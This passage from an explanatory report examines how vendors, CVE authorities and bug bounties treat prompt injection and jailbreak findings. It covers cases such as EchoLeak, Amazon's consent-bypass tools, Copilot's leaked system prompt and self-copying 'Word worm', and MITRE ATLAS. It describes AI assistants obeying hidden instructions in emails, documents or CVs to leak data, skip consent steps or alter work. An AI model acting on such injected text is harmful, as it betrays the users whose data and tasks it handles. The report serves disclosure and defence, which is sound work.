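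A later, more specific GitLab record, CVE-2026-96893 from October 2026, describes a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause commands to run in other users' names. A GitLab employee found the problem, and the company attributed it to the code that assembles the conversation before it reaches the model.

Amazon's CVE-2026-78379, from August 2026, concerns Strands Agents Tools, a package that gives AI agents abilities such as running programs. One tool is supposed to ask a person for consent before it runs Python code, but a crafted prompt could get the agent to use the tool with the consent step turned off. Amazon rated this 9.2 out of 10 on the newest version of CVSS and told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5. It had fixed a very similar problem three weeks earlier, when version 0.8.0 closed a way around the consent step in a different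 tool, as GCVE records.

In both Amazon cases, the fix was made in the tools package. The agent is presumably as easy to fool as before, but it now has to ask a person before it does anything drastic. The second record suggests that Amazon had not looked everywhere for the same mistake. Such oversights are common in software, and this one can be fixed because the package contains a limited number of tools.

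Microsoft's CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, is the closest real counterpart to the email test report. The attacker emailed a user of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the victim didn't have to click anything. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as a multi-stage "cross-prompt injection", its term for indirect prompt injection, and cites it as a case for ordinary coordinated disclosure. Microsoft changed the Copilot service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

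Such an attack is "multi-stage", which helps explain how a supplier can repair the flaw. The hostile instructions must reach the model, the model must find data worth stealing, and the data must then reach the attacker. Microsoft (2025) lists several routes that researchers have demonstrated for getting data out, including images that a chat window loads from outside addresses. A supplier that blocks the route prevents the theft even if the model follows every instruction in the email.

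Some attacks combine injection with ordinary bugs, which gives the supplier more places to intervene. CVE-2026-42824, from June 2026, combined a prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw and let an attacker steal emails, security codes and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after the victim clicked once. Microsoft and the security company Varonis agreed that it was a vulnerability but disagreed about its severity. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click.

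All of these records concern software around a model, as the CVE Program's AI working group would have expected. But they are not a representative sample, because a supplier that could fix a prompt injection vulnerability only by retraining its model would have no corrected version to announce and less reason to publish a record.

### The Copilot findings that Microsoft rejected

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot. Russell had got it to reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection, uploaded a restricted file type past its filter, and run commands in its isolated Linux environment. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases, stating that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

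Microsoft judged the Copilot findings against its bug bar, its published criteria for what counts as a vulnerability and how severe it is. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*, the company decided they did not qualify because the behaviour did not cross a defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or greater privileges.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, and argued that Microsoft therefore could not excuse the behaviour as a limitation that all language models share. That same month, Microsoft was enabling Claude models by default in Copilot for most of its business customers.

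Russell's comparison is a fair criticism of Copilot's quality. It shows that Microsoft could have done better, at least on these inputs, although a model that refuses one wording may accept another. But it doesn't refute Microsoft's main point, that nobody had lost anything, because an avoidable fault isn't necessarily a security fault.

The leaked system prompt is a weak case by itself. TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, doesn't consider such a leak inherently a vulnerability. It becomes one if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the application relies on it to enforce security. The commands Russell ran are also a weak case, because the isolated environment exists so that commands can run without harming anything outside it. If Russell had escaped that environment, Microsoft would almost certainly have accepted the report.

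The upload filter is harder to dismiss because it is ordinary software with an explicit rule, and Russell broke that rule. Microsoft's position makes sense if the filter is a convenience and the isolated environment is what protects its servers. If Microsoft relied on the filter to keep out dangerous files, then Russell bypassed a specific defence, and the CVE Program's rules are fairly favourable to such reports.

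Other CNAs draw the line differently. In November 2026, VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because logged-in users could get its chat assistant to disclose its system prompt. CIRCL lists it with a score of 5.3. VulnCheck reasoned that the leaked instructions help an attacker write further injections. So a leaked system prompt can count as a vulnerability in one company's product but not in another's. Microsoft has the first say over its own products, while an outside company issued the record for OpsTree's.

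VulnCheck's reasoning also exposes a weakness in Microsoft's approach. EchoLeak needed several stages, some of which might have looked harmless alone. A supplier that closes every report that doesn't identify a victim may dismiss behaviour that later becomes an early stage of an attack. Still, a security team can't treat every odd behaviour as the first stage of an attack, or it would never close a report.

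Microsoft does accept injection reports when there is a victim. On 13 January, about a week after Russell's disclosure, it patched the flaw behind an attack called Reprompt, which Varonis had reported the previous August. A victim who clicked a link lost control of their Copilot session, and the attacker could extract their data, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Later in the year Microsoft issued a server-side patch for another Varonis discovery and gave it an ID, CVE-2026-24301. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an attack that chained several flaws, using malicious links and planting false memories in the assistant.

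Microsoft's written rules are consistent with these decisions. Its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot normally pays nothing for injections without a security impact "on users other than the attacker". GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lists prompt injection among ineligible submissions, but it wants to hear if its coding agent reaches something outside the repository it was assigned or makes changes that skip a required review. Both companies treat injection as a technique and need a report to show what it achieved.

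This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, and it correctly classifies the email that leaks files. Its drawback is that the company defines the boundaries. An assistant with access to everything has very few boundaries to cross, so a careless design could produce fewer valid reports than a careful one.

### If prompt injection can never be fully fixed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the most influential pessimistic argument about prompt injection, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

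The argument starts from the fact that a language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritize some parts or by marking the email as data. But these distinctions aren't built into the underlying process, so there is no guarantee that the model will follow them.

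Filters for suspicious phrases don't guarantee protection, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails. If an attacker sends 300 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. David C advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a company logs what its model tries to do, the failed attempts may alert it to an attacker who is practising.

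David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that somebody will confuse it and should limit the damage that could follow. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language model.

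Prompt injection in general would not qualify as a security vulnerability under Transluce's definition, which requires a specific and feasible fix. The CVE Program's rules don't require a fix, and David C continues to call injection a class of vulnerability. That isn't a contradiction, because the class can be permanent while individual products get better or worse. GitLab and Amazon both repaired particular products without eliminating any model's susceptibility to injected instructions.

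David C also passes on a design rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't let a stranger search an employee's files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either.

The rule can also be used to test reports. GitLab had a vulnerability because its assistant read a private discussion for an attacker who couldn't access it directly. By Microsoft's account, Russell gained nothing that a Copilot user wasn't already entitled to, so those findings fail the test. A report about the assistant that leaks its user's files passes easily. A supplier could no longer reply that all models are easily fooled, because the complaint would be about the privileges the supplier had given to such a model.

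The test has a drawback. An assistant that loses access to files and calendars whenever it reads outside mail can't answer an email asking for a meeting next Tuesday, and such tasks are a large part of why people buy it. Asking the user to approve each risky action is a compromise, provided the user reads the requests. If suppliers reject this as too annoying, a strict CNA would have to consider nearly every useful email assistant vulnerable.

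Suppliers could instead treat prompt injection as a known limitation that nobody needs to report again. Microsoft's bounty terms would allow this, since reports typically earn nothing if they concern known vulnerabilities or types of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Investigation of a permanent weakness could go on forever. However, Microsoft has assigned vulnerability IDs to EchoLeak and later attacks, which suggests that it hasn't applied the exclusion so broadly.

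Limiting a model's privileges does not help at all when the harm is in the text it was asked to write. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, July 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that made Copilot quietly alter a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, where they could infect the next document. Neither of Microsoft's two fixes closed the underlying flaw. The attack plainly harms integrity, so it deserves to be called a vulnerability. But to carry it out, Copilot needed only permission to write the report.

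Reports of this kind have not slowed down. On 5 December 2026, a year after David C's warning, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered three more ways to steal Copilot users' data.

An applicant who hides instructions in a CV poses the same difficulty for a screening model as the Word worm. David C uses this as an example of indirect injection. The model's only privilege is scoring the applicant, which the applicant shouldn't be able to do. Under the rule about privileges, the model would have to lose that privilege as soon as it began to read the CV. An employer could have a person check the results or stop using a language model for the job, but can't expect a patch.

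## What AI companies agree to receive

Most people who find a fault in an AI product look for the company's reporting page rather than the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The page lists the products and problems the company accepts reports about, and sometimes what it pays. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish such rules and treat ordinary software bugs as security matters, but they handle prompt injections differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't pay the general public for jailbreaks.

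| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Bugs that threaten its systems, software or data | Bugs in its infrastructure and code | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Attacks that take another user's data or act in their name; theft of a model |
| Safety or abuse | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaked company secrets | A mailbox for safety concerns | Abuse of product features, in the same reward programme as security | Content issues, with no severity rating |
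| Jailbreaks | A separate channel; occasional private bounties | The same mailbox; an invitation-only bounty | A feedback tool inside each product | Depends on the content and on how easy it is to find elsewhere |
| Examples of what it refuses | Rude language; facts that a search engine finds | Unverified reports from scanners or AI | False answers | Leaked system prompts |
| What it pays for | Security, up to $172,000 with bonuses; safety, up to $7,500 at launch | Security bugs; universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Security and abuse in AI products, up to $20,000 | Copilot injections that affect other users |

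### The same email at four companies

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that carry a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection that makes somebody else's agent leak information or do something harmful, so an email that makes an assistant leak its user's files counts as a safety issue. Reports that users can reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in the older Security Bug Bounty. Staff from both programmes sort the submissions and may move a report from one to the other.

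The reward for a report depends on which programme accepts it. At launch, the Safety Bug Bounty paid up to $7,500, while the security programme paid up to $100,000, according to the reporter Tom Quinn. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists a base bounty of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT. Exceptional findings can earn a base of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The finder of the email attack therefore has a good reason to argue that it is a security vulnerability. They could cite OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs, which covers threats to the confidentiality of data.

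Google covers the same attack in the programme it created for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward of $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from flagship products, which include the Gemini apps and the AI features in Google Search. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000. Google pays for what an attack does to a victim, so a prompt injection that makes Gemini email somebody's files to a stranger can qualify, even though SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions. An injection that only makes Gemini write something odd is a content issue.

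Google drew nearly the same line in 2023, when it first published criteria for AI reports. It accepted prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed the state of their accounts. It rejected jailbreaks and false statements by the model if they affected only the user's own session. Google has since changed the programme's rewards and name much more than that line.

Microsoft's version is the most detailed. In its bug bar for AI, Microsoft rates an injection "Critical" if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in their name, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating falls to "Important". The email test report would be rated "Critical" if the injection worked like EchoLeak, which required no click. Microsoft announced the classification in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI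 Systems*.

The bug bar also covers attacks that extract information from a model through ordinary use. A vulnerability is critical if it lets someone copy a confidential model by asking it questions, and moderate if it lets them work out whether a particular person's record was in confidential training data. Extracting a system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability, which is consistent with Microsoft's response to Russell's findings about Copilot.

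Whether Anthropic accepts a report of prompt injection could depend on how the finder describes the attack. Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with the content of a model's responses. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A finder who wrote that Claude had obeyed a malicious email might seem to be complaining about a response, but one who wrote that the application let Claude send files to a stranger without asking the user would be describing a flaw in code.

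Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that step. But Anthropic is working on a broader fix and warns that it will probably close many of these reports as duplicates. Users can also choose a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

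### Agents and unfair models

OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of harmful actions by an agent if the finder can show "plausible and material harm", which could include the report about an agent that enters another organisation's system. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists stricter conditions. An attacker must be able to abuse the problem, the finder must be able to reproduce it consistently, and the testing must not endanger anybody's real account.

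In the test report, nobody attacked the agent, and it may never do the same thing again. The organisation it entered could supply logs but probably couldn't show how to reproduce the break-in. A researcher might recreate the situation with test accounts and find a way for an attacker to trigger the behaviour. OpenAI could accept a report of that finding, but it would describe a different failure from the original.

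The biased screening model fits Microsoft's list better than the others. The list's content categories include "Fairness", which covers treating people unequally because of their demographics. Microsoft classes content issues as in or out of scope for investigation but doesn't rate their severity, and it encourages submissions about harm to society. But Microsoft concentrates on finished services open to the public or built into its own products. If an employer had built a private screening tool on one of Microsoft's models, an applicant would have trouble showing that the complaint was in scope.

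The lack of severity ratings matters because security staff use them to decide what to work on first. A prompt injection that steals email without the user clicking anything is rated critical, but a model that scores one group of applicants too low has no severity rating, however many people it affects. Microsoft describes its content standards as still developing, so it may add ratings later.

### Private markets for jailbreaks

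People can report a new jailbreak to any of the four companies, but usually not through a public bounty. OpenAI asks people to use separate channels for safety problems, and Anthropic provides a mailbox. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and "alignment issues" through the feedback tools in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Microsoft assesses the jailbreak's output, including its depth and whether the information is readily available elsewhere. One of Microsoft's named categories includes chemical weapon instructions that aren't readily available to the public.

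SecurityWeek notes that a content report should include the model, the context and other technical details. A feedback tool inside the product can collect these more reliably than a person writing an email. But someone who discovers a technique that works on eight companies' products would have to use several such tools, and may not know whether anyone has read the reports.

*Anthropic* (2026), published by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr on 5 December 2026, reports a researcher's claim that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about jailbreaks and that one jailbreak still works. The claim is one person's account. In July, the researcher and collaborators from CERT at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. Anthropic promises in its bounty policy to acknowledge reports within three business days, but that policy excludes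 jailbreaks.

Anthropic nevertheless buys some jailbreaks, and has for more than two years. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, according to its *Model safety bug bounty*. Invited participants tested a safety system before its release. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that a flaw had to be repeatable and produce many kinds of forbidden answer.

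A second programme in 2025 offered up to $25,000. It ended on 22 May, when participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media if they revealed information about biological threats.

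By mid-2026 the top reward had reached $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. To win it, a researcher needs a new technique that makes Claude answer a predetermined set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI has run similar private campaigns for biological risks. One offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got past all five test questions. That campaign covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and lasted about three months.

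These programmes are much easier to run with fixed questions than with an open invitation. The company doesn't have to debate whether a rude poem or a vague description of a toxin is harmful enough, because it has already decided which answers the model must not give. Its staff can test the jailbreak on every question.

However, few people can take part, because both companies choose the participants, usually want relevant experience, and require a non-disclosure agreement. Someone without that experience who finds a universal jailbreak has little chance of entering, even if the technique is better than anything the invited researchers have found. The public also learns little about what the winners discovered.

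Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a more open programme called 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists 41 of these products from 14 organisations, including twelve from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic, and has a further entry for other models.

| Type of flaw | 0DIN's price |
|---|---|
| Revealing the system prompt | $100 |
| Getting past a model's guardrails | $500 to $1,000 |
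| Escaping the isolated environment where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Slipping harmful material into what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| Extracting a model's weights | $15,000 |

0DIN limits what it accepts too. It rejects jailbreaks about illicit drugs for all nine Anthropic products, and it also rejects jailbreaks that violate copyright for some other companies' models. The $100 for a system prompt is largely theoretical, because the list marks that category as not applicable to any product.

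Mozilla's 0DIN pays at most $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, while Anthropic may pay $35,000 for a universal one. The gap would make sense if ordinary jailbreaks are easy to find, and it suggests that jailbreaks shouldn't all be treated as the same kind of report. For the test report about a prompt that works on several companies' models, 0DIN has the advantage of covering all of them in one place. But Mozilla can't retrain another company's model, so buying the report leads to a fix only if the developer is willing to act.

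### Which reports get a CVE ID

A company can accept a report, fix the problem and pay the finder without creating a public record. OpenAI usually decides whether a report about its own products should get a CVE ID, because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Its November 2025 assignment policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025).

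OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false model output stated as fact) and "policy bypasses". This rules out most of the extra problems that might have counted as vulnerabilities under the part of the CVE Program's definition that covers security policy violations. OpenAI can defend the exclusion by arguing that its content rules aren't security policies, but it still calls the excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

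Another limit, which may affect more reports, is that OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. An email attack on ChatGPT could therefore expose a user's files and earn its finder a reward without getting a CVE Record. OpenAI also withholds IDs from misconfigurations and from changes that only add a layer of defence. It usually assigns one when a flaw affects software that people install, especially if they have to update it.

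Excluding server-side problems is reasonable if CVE IDs exist only to tell customers what to update. But Microsoft gave EchoLeak an ID even though customers had nothing to install. Someone who compared Microsoft's CVE Records with OpenAI's might conclude that Copilot leaks data more often than ChatGPT, but part of the difference would come from the companies' rules for assigning IDs.

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, which lets it decide first how to handle reports about Claude. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) counts it as the 282nd CNA in the United States. Callahan is mainly concerned that AI now finds bugs faster than the disclosure system can process them.

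Companies and finders can also disagree about ordinary code. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, which is labeled "Disputed", describes a way to run commands on a user's machine by giving Claude Code a malicious file path. The supposed flaw is in a utility that opens a text editor, and it doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

Both companies ask finders to delay publication. OpenAI asks them not to publicise a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and will then agree a timetable for publication with them. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. If the bounty were the only way to request a CVE ID from Anthropic, the condition that researchers wait would probably conflict with the CVE Program's 2026 rule against restricting publication.

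From 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days to deal with serious bugs that it reports to them, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The deadline is this short because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same bug. That reason applies equally to bugs in Anthropic's own products, but a finder who followed Anthropic's policy for those could wait much longer.

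### What 264 vendors accept

The four large companies are unusual in having detailed rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), first released as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, provides the broadest evidence about the rest of the industry. Its sample comes from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. After duplicates were merged, the sample contained 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building them.

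The researchers searched bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website for its vulnerability reporting policy. They collected 168 documents and divided them into standard parts such as scope, rewards and rules for testing. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, 8% offered little more than a contact address, and the remaining 36% had no reporting channel.

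Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers extracted 422 passages from these companies' policies and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One researcher then coded the rest.

The results show how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of problem.

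| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These percentages are based on small counts. The 27% of policies that accept jailbreaks, for example, is three out of eleven. But the pattern is plausible and matches the rules of the largest companies. Vendors readily accept reports about their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but are much more reluctant to accept reports of harm from what a model writes.

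Piao and colleagues point out that policies usually accept an AI vulnerability if they define it by its result, such as access to somebody's data, and are more likely to exclude one they define by a technique, such as jailbreaking. A finder who wants a report accepted should therefore begin with what an attacker gains.

The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 companies "proactive" because these explained how to report at least some AI problems. Nine of them are active supporters, such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which give detailed guidance. Another 29 add AI products or problems to their existing lists, and eight direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The largest profile, "silent", contains 115 companies that accept security reports but give no guidance about AI.

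The other 103 are classed as "restrictive", which is a little misleading because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The remaining 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, which doesn't necessarily mean they are hostile to reports about AI. A lack of published rules for AI vulnerabilities doesn't amount to refusal either. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, had no such rules but still repaired a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

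Most companies that paid for AI vulnerabilities priced them like other bugs. Of the 33 bounties with public prices, 20 used the same scale for AI and ordinary vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI problems than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI problem exceeded its top reward for an ordinary vulnerability.

The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the database relies heavily on news reports and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed. Even so, the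 companies' reporting programmes would not have covered many of the failures that reach the public.

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) is a conference poster about the same 264 companies. It has no new sample, so it can't show whether policies have improved since the researchers finished collecting changes in August 2025. At least one important policy has changed. The study listed OpenAI among the companies that offered only an unpaid channel for AI issues, but OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

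### Why the scope is narrow

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it wrote that problems with model safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Investigating them takes a lot of research by specialists. Similarly, ITPro reports that a problem must have a clear remedy to be valid under OpenAI's newer safety programme, because the company wants to reward "bug fixes" and not suggestions for general improvement.

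This difficulty doesn't by itself justify refusing to pay. Google has long paid for problems that it can't fully repair. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an "abuse risk" as a useful feature that somebody can misuse, such as posting reviews on Google Maps. Google can't remove the review feature, but it would pay for a technique that used many fake reviews to change a business's rating without detection. It wouldn't pay for a report that one restaurant seemed to have fake reviews.

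The same approach could work for jailbreaks. A company could reward a technique that defeats a guardrail across many dangerous requests and ignore individual bad answers. Google already had a way to set such rewards. A copy of its abuse rules from March 2025 based payments of between $100 and $13,337 on the likely harm and the probability of an attack, but the rules excluded jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that Google gave two reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for a rude joke but not for help with biological weapons, which could harm people other than the user.

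Poor reproducibility is another common reason to reject a report. OpenAI's safety programme accepts a third-party prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it bears little relation to the danger. An injection that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

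The threshold is also hard to apply fairly. If an attack works half the time and OpenAI's staff try it ten times, they have about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, and might then reject a valid report. The critic who compared the companies' programmes considers the 50% rule far too strict, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. OpenAI does consider less reliable attacks if the harm is great, but the finder has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

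A lower threshold would require more testing. A company could automate this cheaply for text-only attacks, because it owns the model and can run the same prompt hundreds of times. Agents are harder to test because each attempt may need a new mailbox, set of files and website, and a person may have to check what the agent did.

The third reason is the volume of reports, for which the companies have strong recent evidence. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which serves many projects, has also paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5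 Million* (2026).

Because of Google's pause, even the clearest of the test reports can lose its reward. Someone who found that an open-source Google library ran hostile code when it opened a model file could no longer use the programme designed for such bugs. Google suggests using its other reward programmes, and its cloud programme may accept some of these reports. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

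An open bounty for jailbreaks would probably attract even more submissions. An engineer can check a false report about a library by looking for the bug it names, but a slightly reworded jailbreak may actually work. If a company paid $500 for every successful prompt and someone's software produced a thousand in a day, the company would owe $500,000 and might have learned about only one weakness. It would need a rule for deciding which prompts use the same technique, and finders would dispute its decisions.

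However, most companies with written exclusions had them because they didn't consider the behaviour a security problem, not because of volume. When Piao and colleagues counted the reasons in companies' policies, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

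Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that supports the companies: nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop people from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison fits a chatbot that polishes an insult, but not one that supplies knowledge the user didn't have. The researchers also conclude from the companies' statements that vendors appear to be selling products they know they can never completely fix.

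### Cost and publicity

A narrow scope also saves money and limits bad publicity, and some critics suspect that these are motives. The Effective Altruism Forum critic found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, which the critic gives as its start date, although the public launch came some months later. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI might be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money, or too few researchers might know about the programme. The critic thinks OpenAI's systems were probably already fairly robust, but adds that outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepted or rejected.

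The large companies are willing to spend money on security. OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges on average in November 2026, and Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025. By October 2025, researchers had earned just over $430,000 in total for vulnerabilities in Google's AI products, about 2.5% of what Google paid for all bugs in 2025 alone. The existing AI rewards are a minor expense, so any saving comes mostly from the reports the companies exclude.

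It is more troubling that reporting policies can keep jailbreaks out of the public record, whether or not the companies intended this. Under OpenAI's policy, a jailbreak of ChatGPT gets no CVE ID. OpenAI need not publish a record if the finder uses a feedback form, and finders who enter a private bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC, an outside coordinator, published its two jailbreak notes because researchers went to it. Customers can't learn from the companies' disclosure programmes which chatbot has the most reliable guardrails.

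Critics propose modest remedies. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track reports about harmful content, even if they don't pay for them, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. The Effective Altruism Forum critic wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and the amounts paid, but without details that would help an attacker. Publishing these examples would cost little compared with the bounties. Finders would waste less time on reports a company would never accept, and outsiders could see whether it rejects jailbreaks because they are trivial or because they are embarrassing.

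## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks rather than flaws

A report can describe a working attack even if every company that receives it declines to call it a vulnerability. In 2025, the security firm Lumia showed that an attacker could copy login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop applications, then use them to read the victim's conversations and interfere with new ones. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, meaning the attacker already had access to the victim's computer. Microsoft replied that the attack didn't bypass a security boundary and so didn't merit a CVE ID. OpenAI also closed the report and said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes the attack anyway, and the three replies.

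ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. Its basic unit is the technique, something an attacker does. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product, and a CVE Record identifies one vulnerability and the versions that have it. An attacker may use one technique against many vulnerable products, but a technique can also succeed without any vulnerability. Phishing, for example, has an entry in ATLAS, but it works by deceiving people, which no software update can prevent.

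### Goals, means and evidence

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of October 2020. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and wrote in the introduction to the project's code (MITRE, *ATLAS*) that it wanted to present the threats "in a way familiar to security researchers". The website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). By May 2026 ATLAS had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and the July release had at least 68 case studies. ATT&CK is still much larger, with 227 techniques in its section on business networks alone (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

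ATLAS groups its techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Every tactic's description begins with the words "The adversary is". Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, which are specific to AI, are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on. One technique can serve several goals. An attacker may jailbreak a model to get a forbidden answer or to make an agent use tools on the attacker's behalf.

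The catalogue also lists mitigations, such as guardrails and logs of requests to a model. Unlike the fix in a security advisory, each can apply to many products.

The evidence in ATLAS comes from case studies, each of which MITRE labels an "Incident" or an "Exercise". Of the first 67, only 18 are incidents, and the other 49 are mostly demonstrations by researchers and security companies. The small share of incidents isn't necessarily a defect, because researchers may publish an attack before criminals try it, and victims often keep quiet. But the number of case studies can't be used to estimate how common an attack is.

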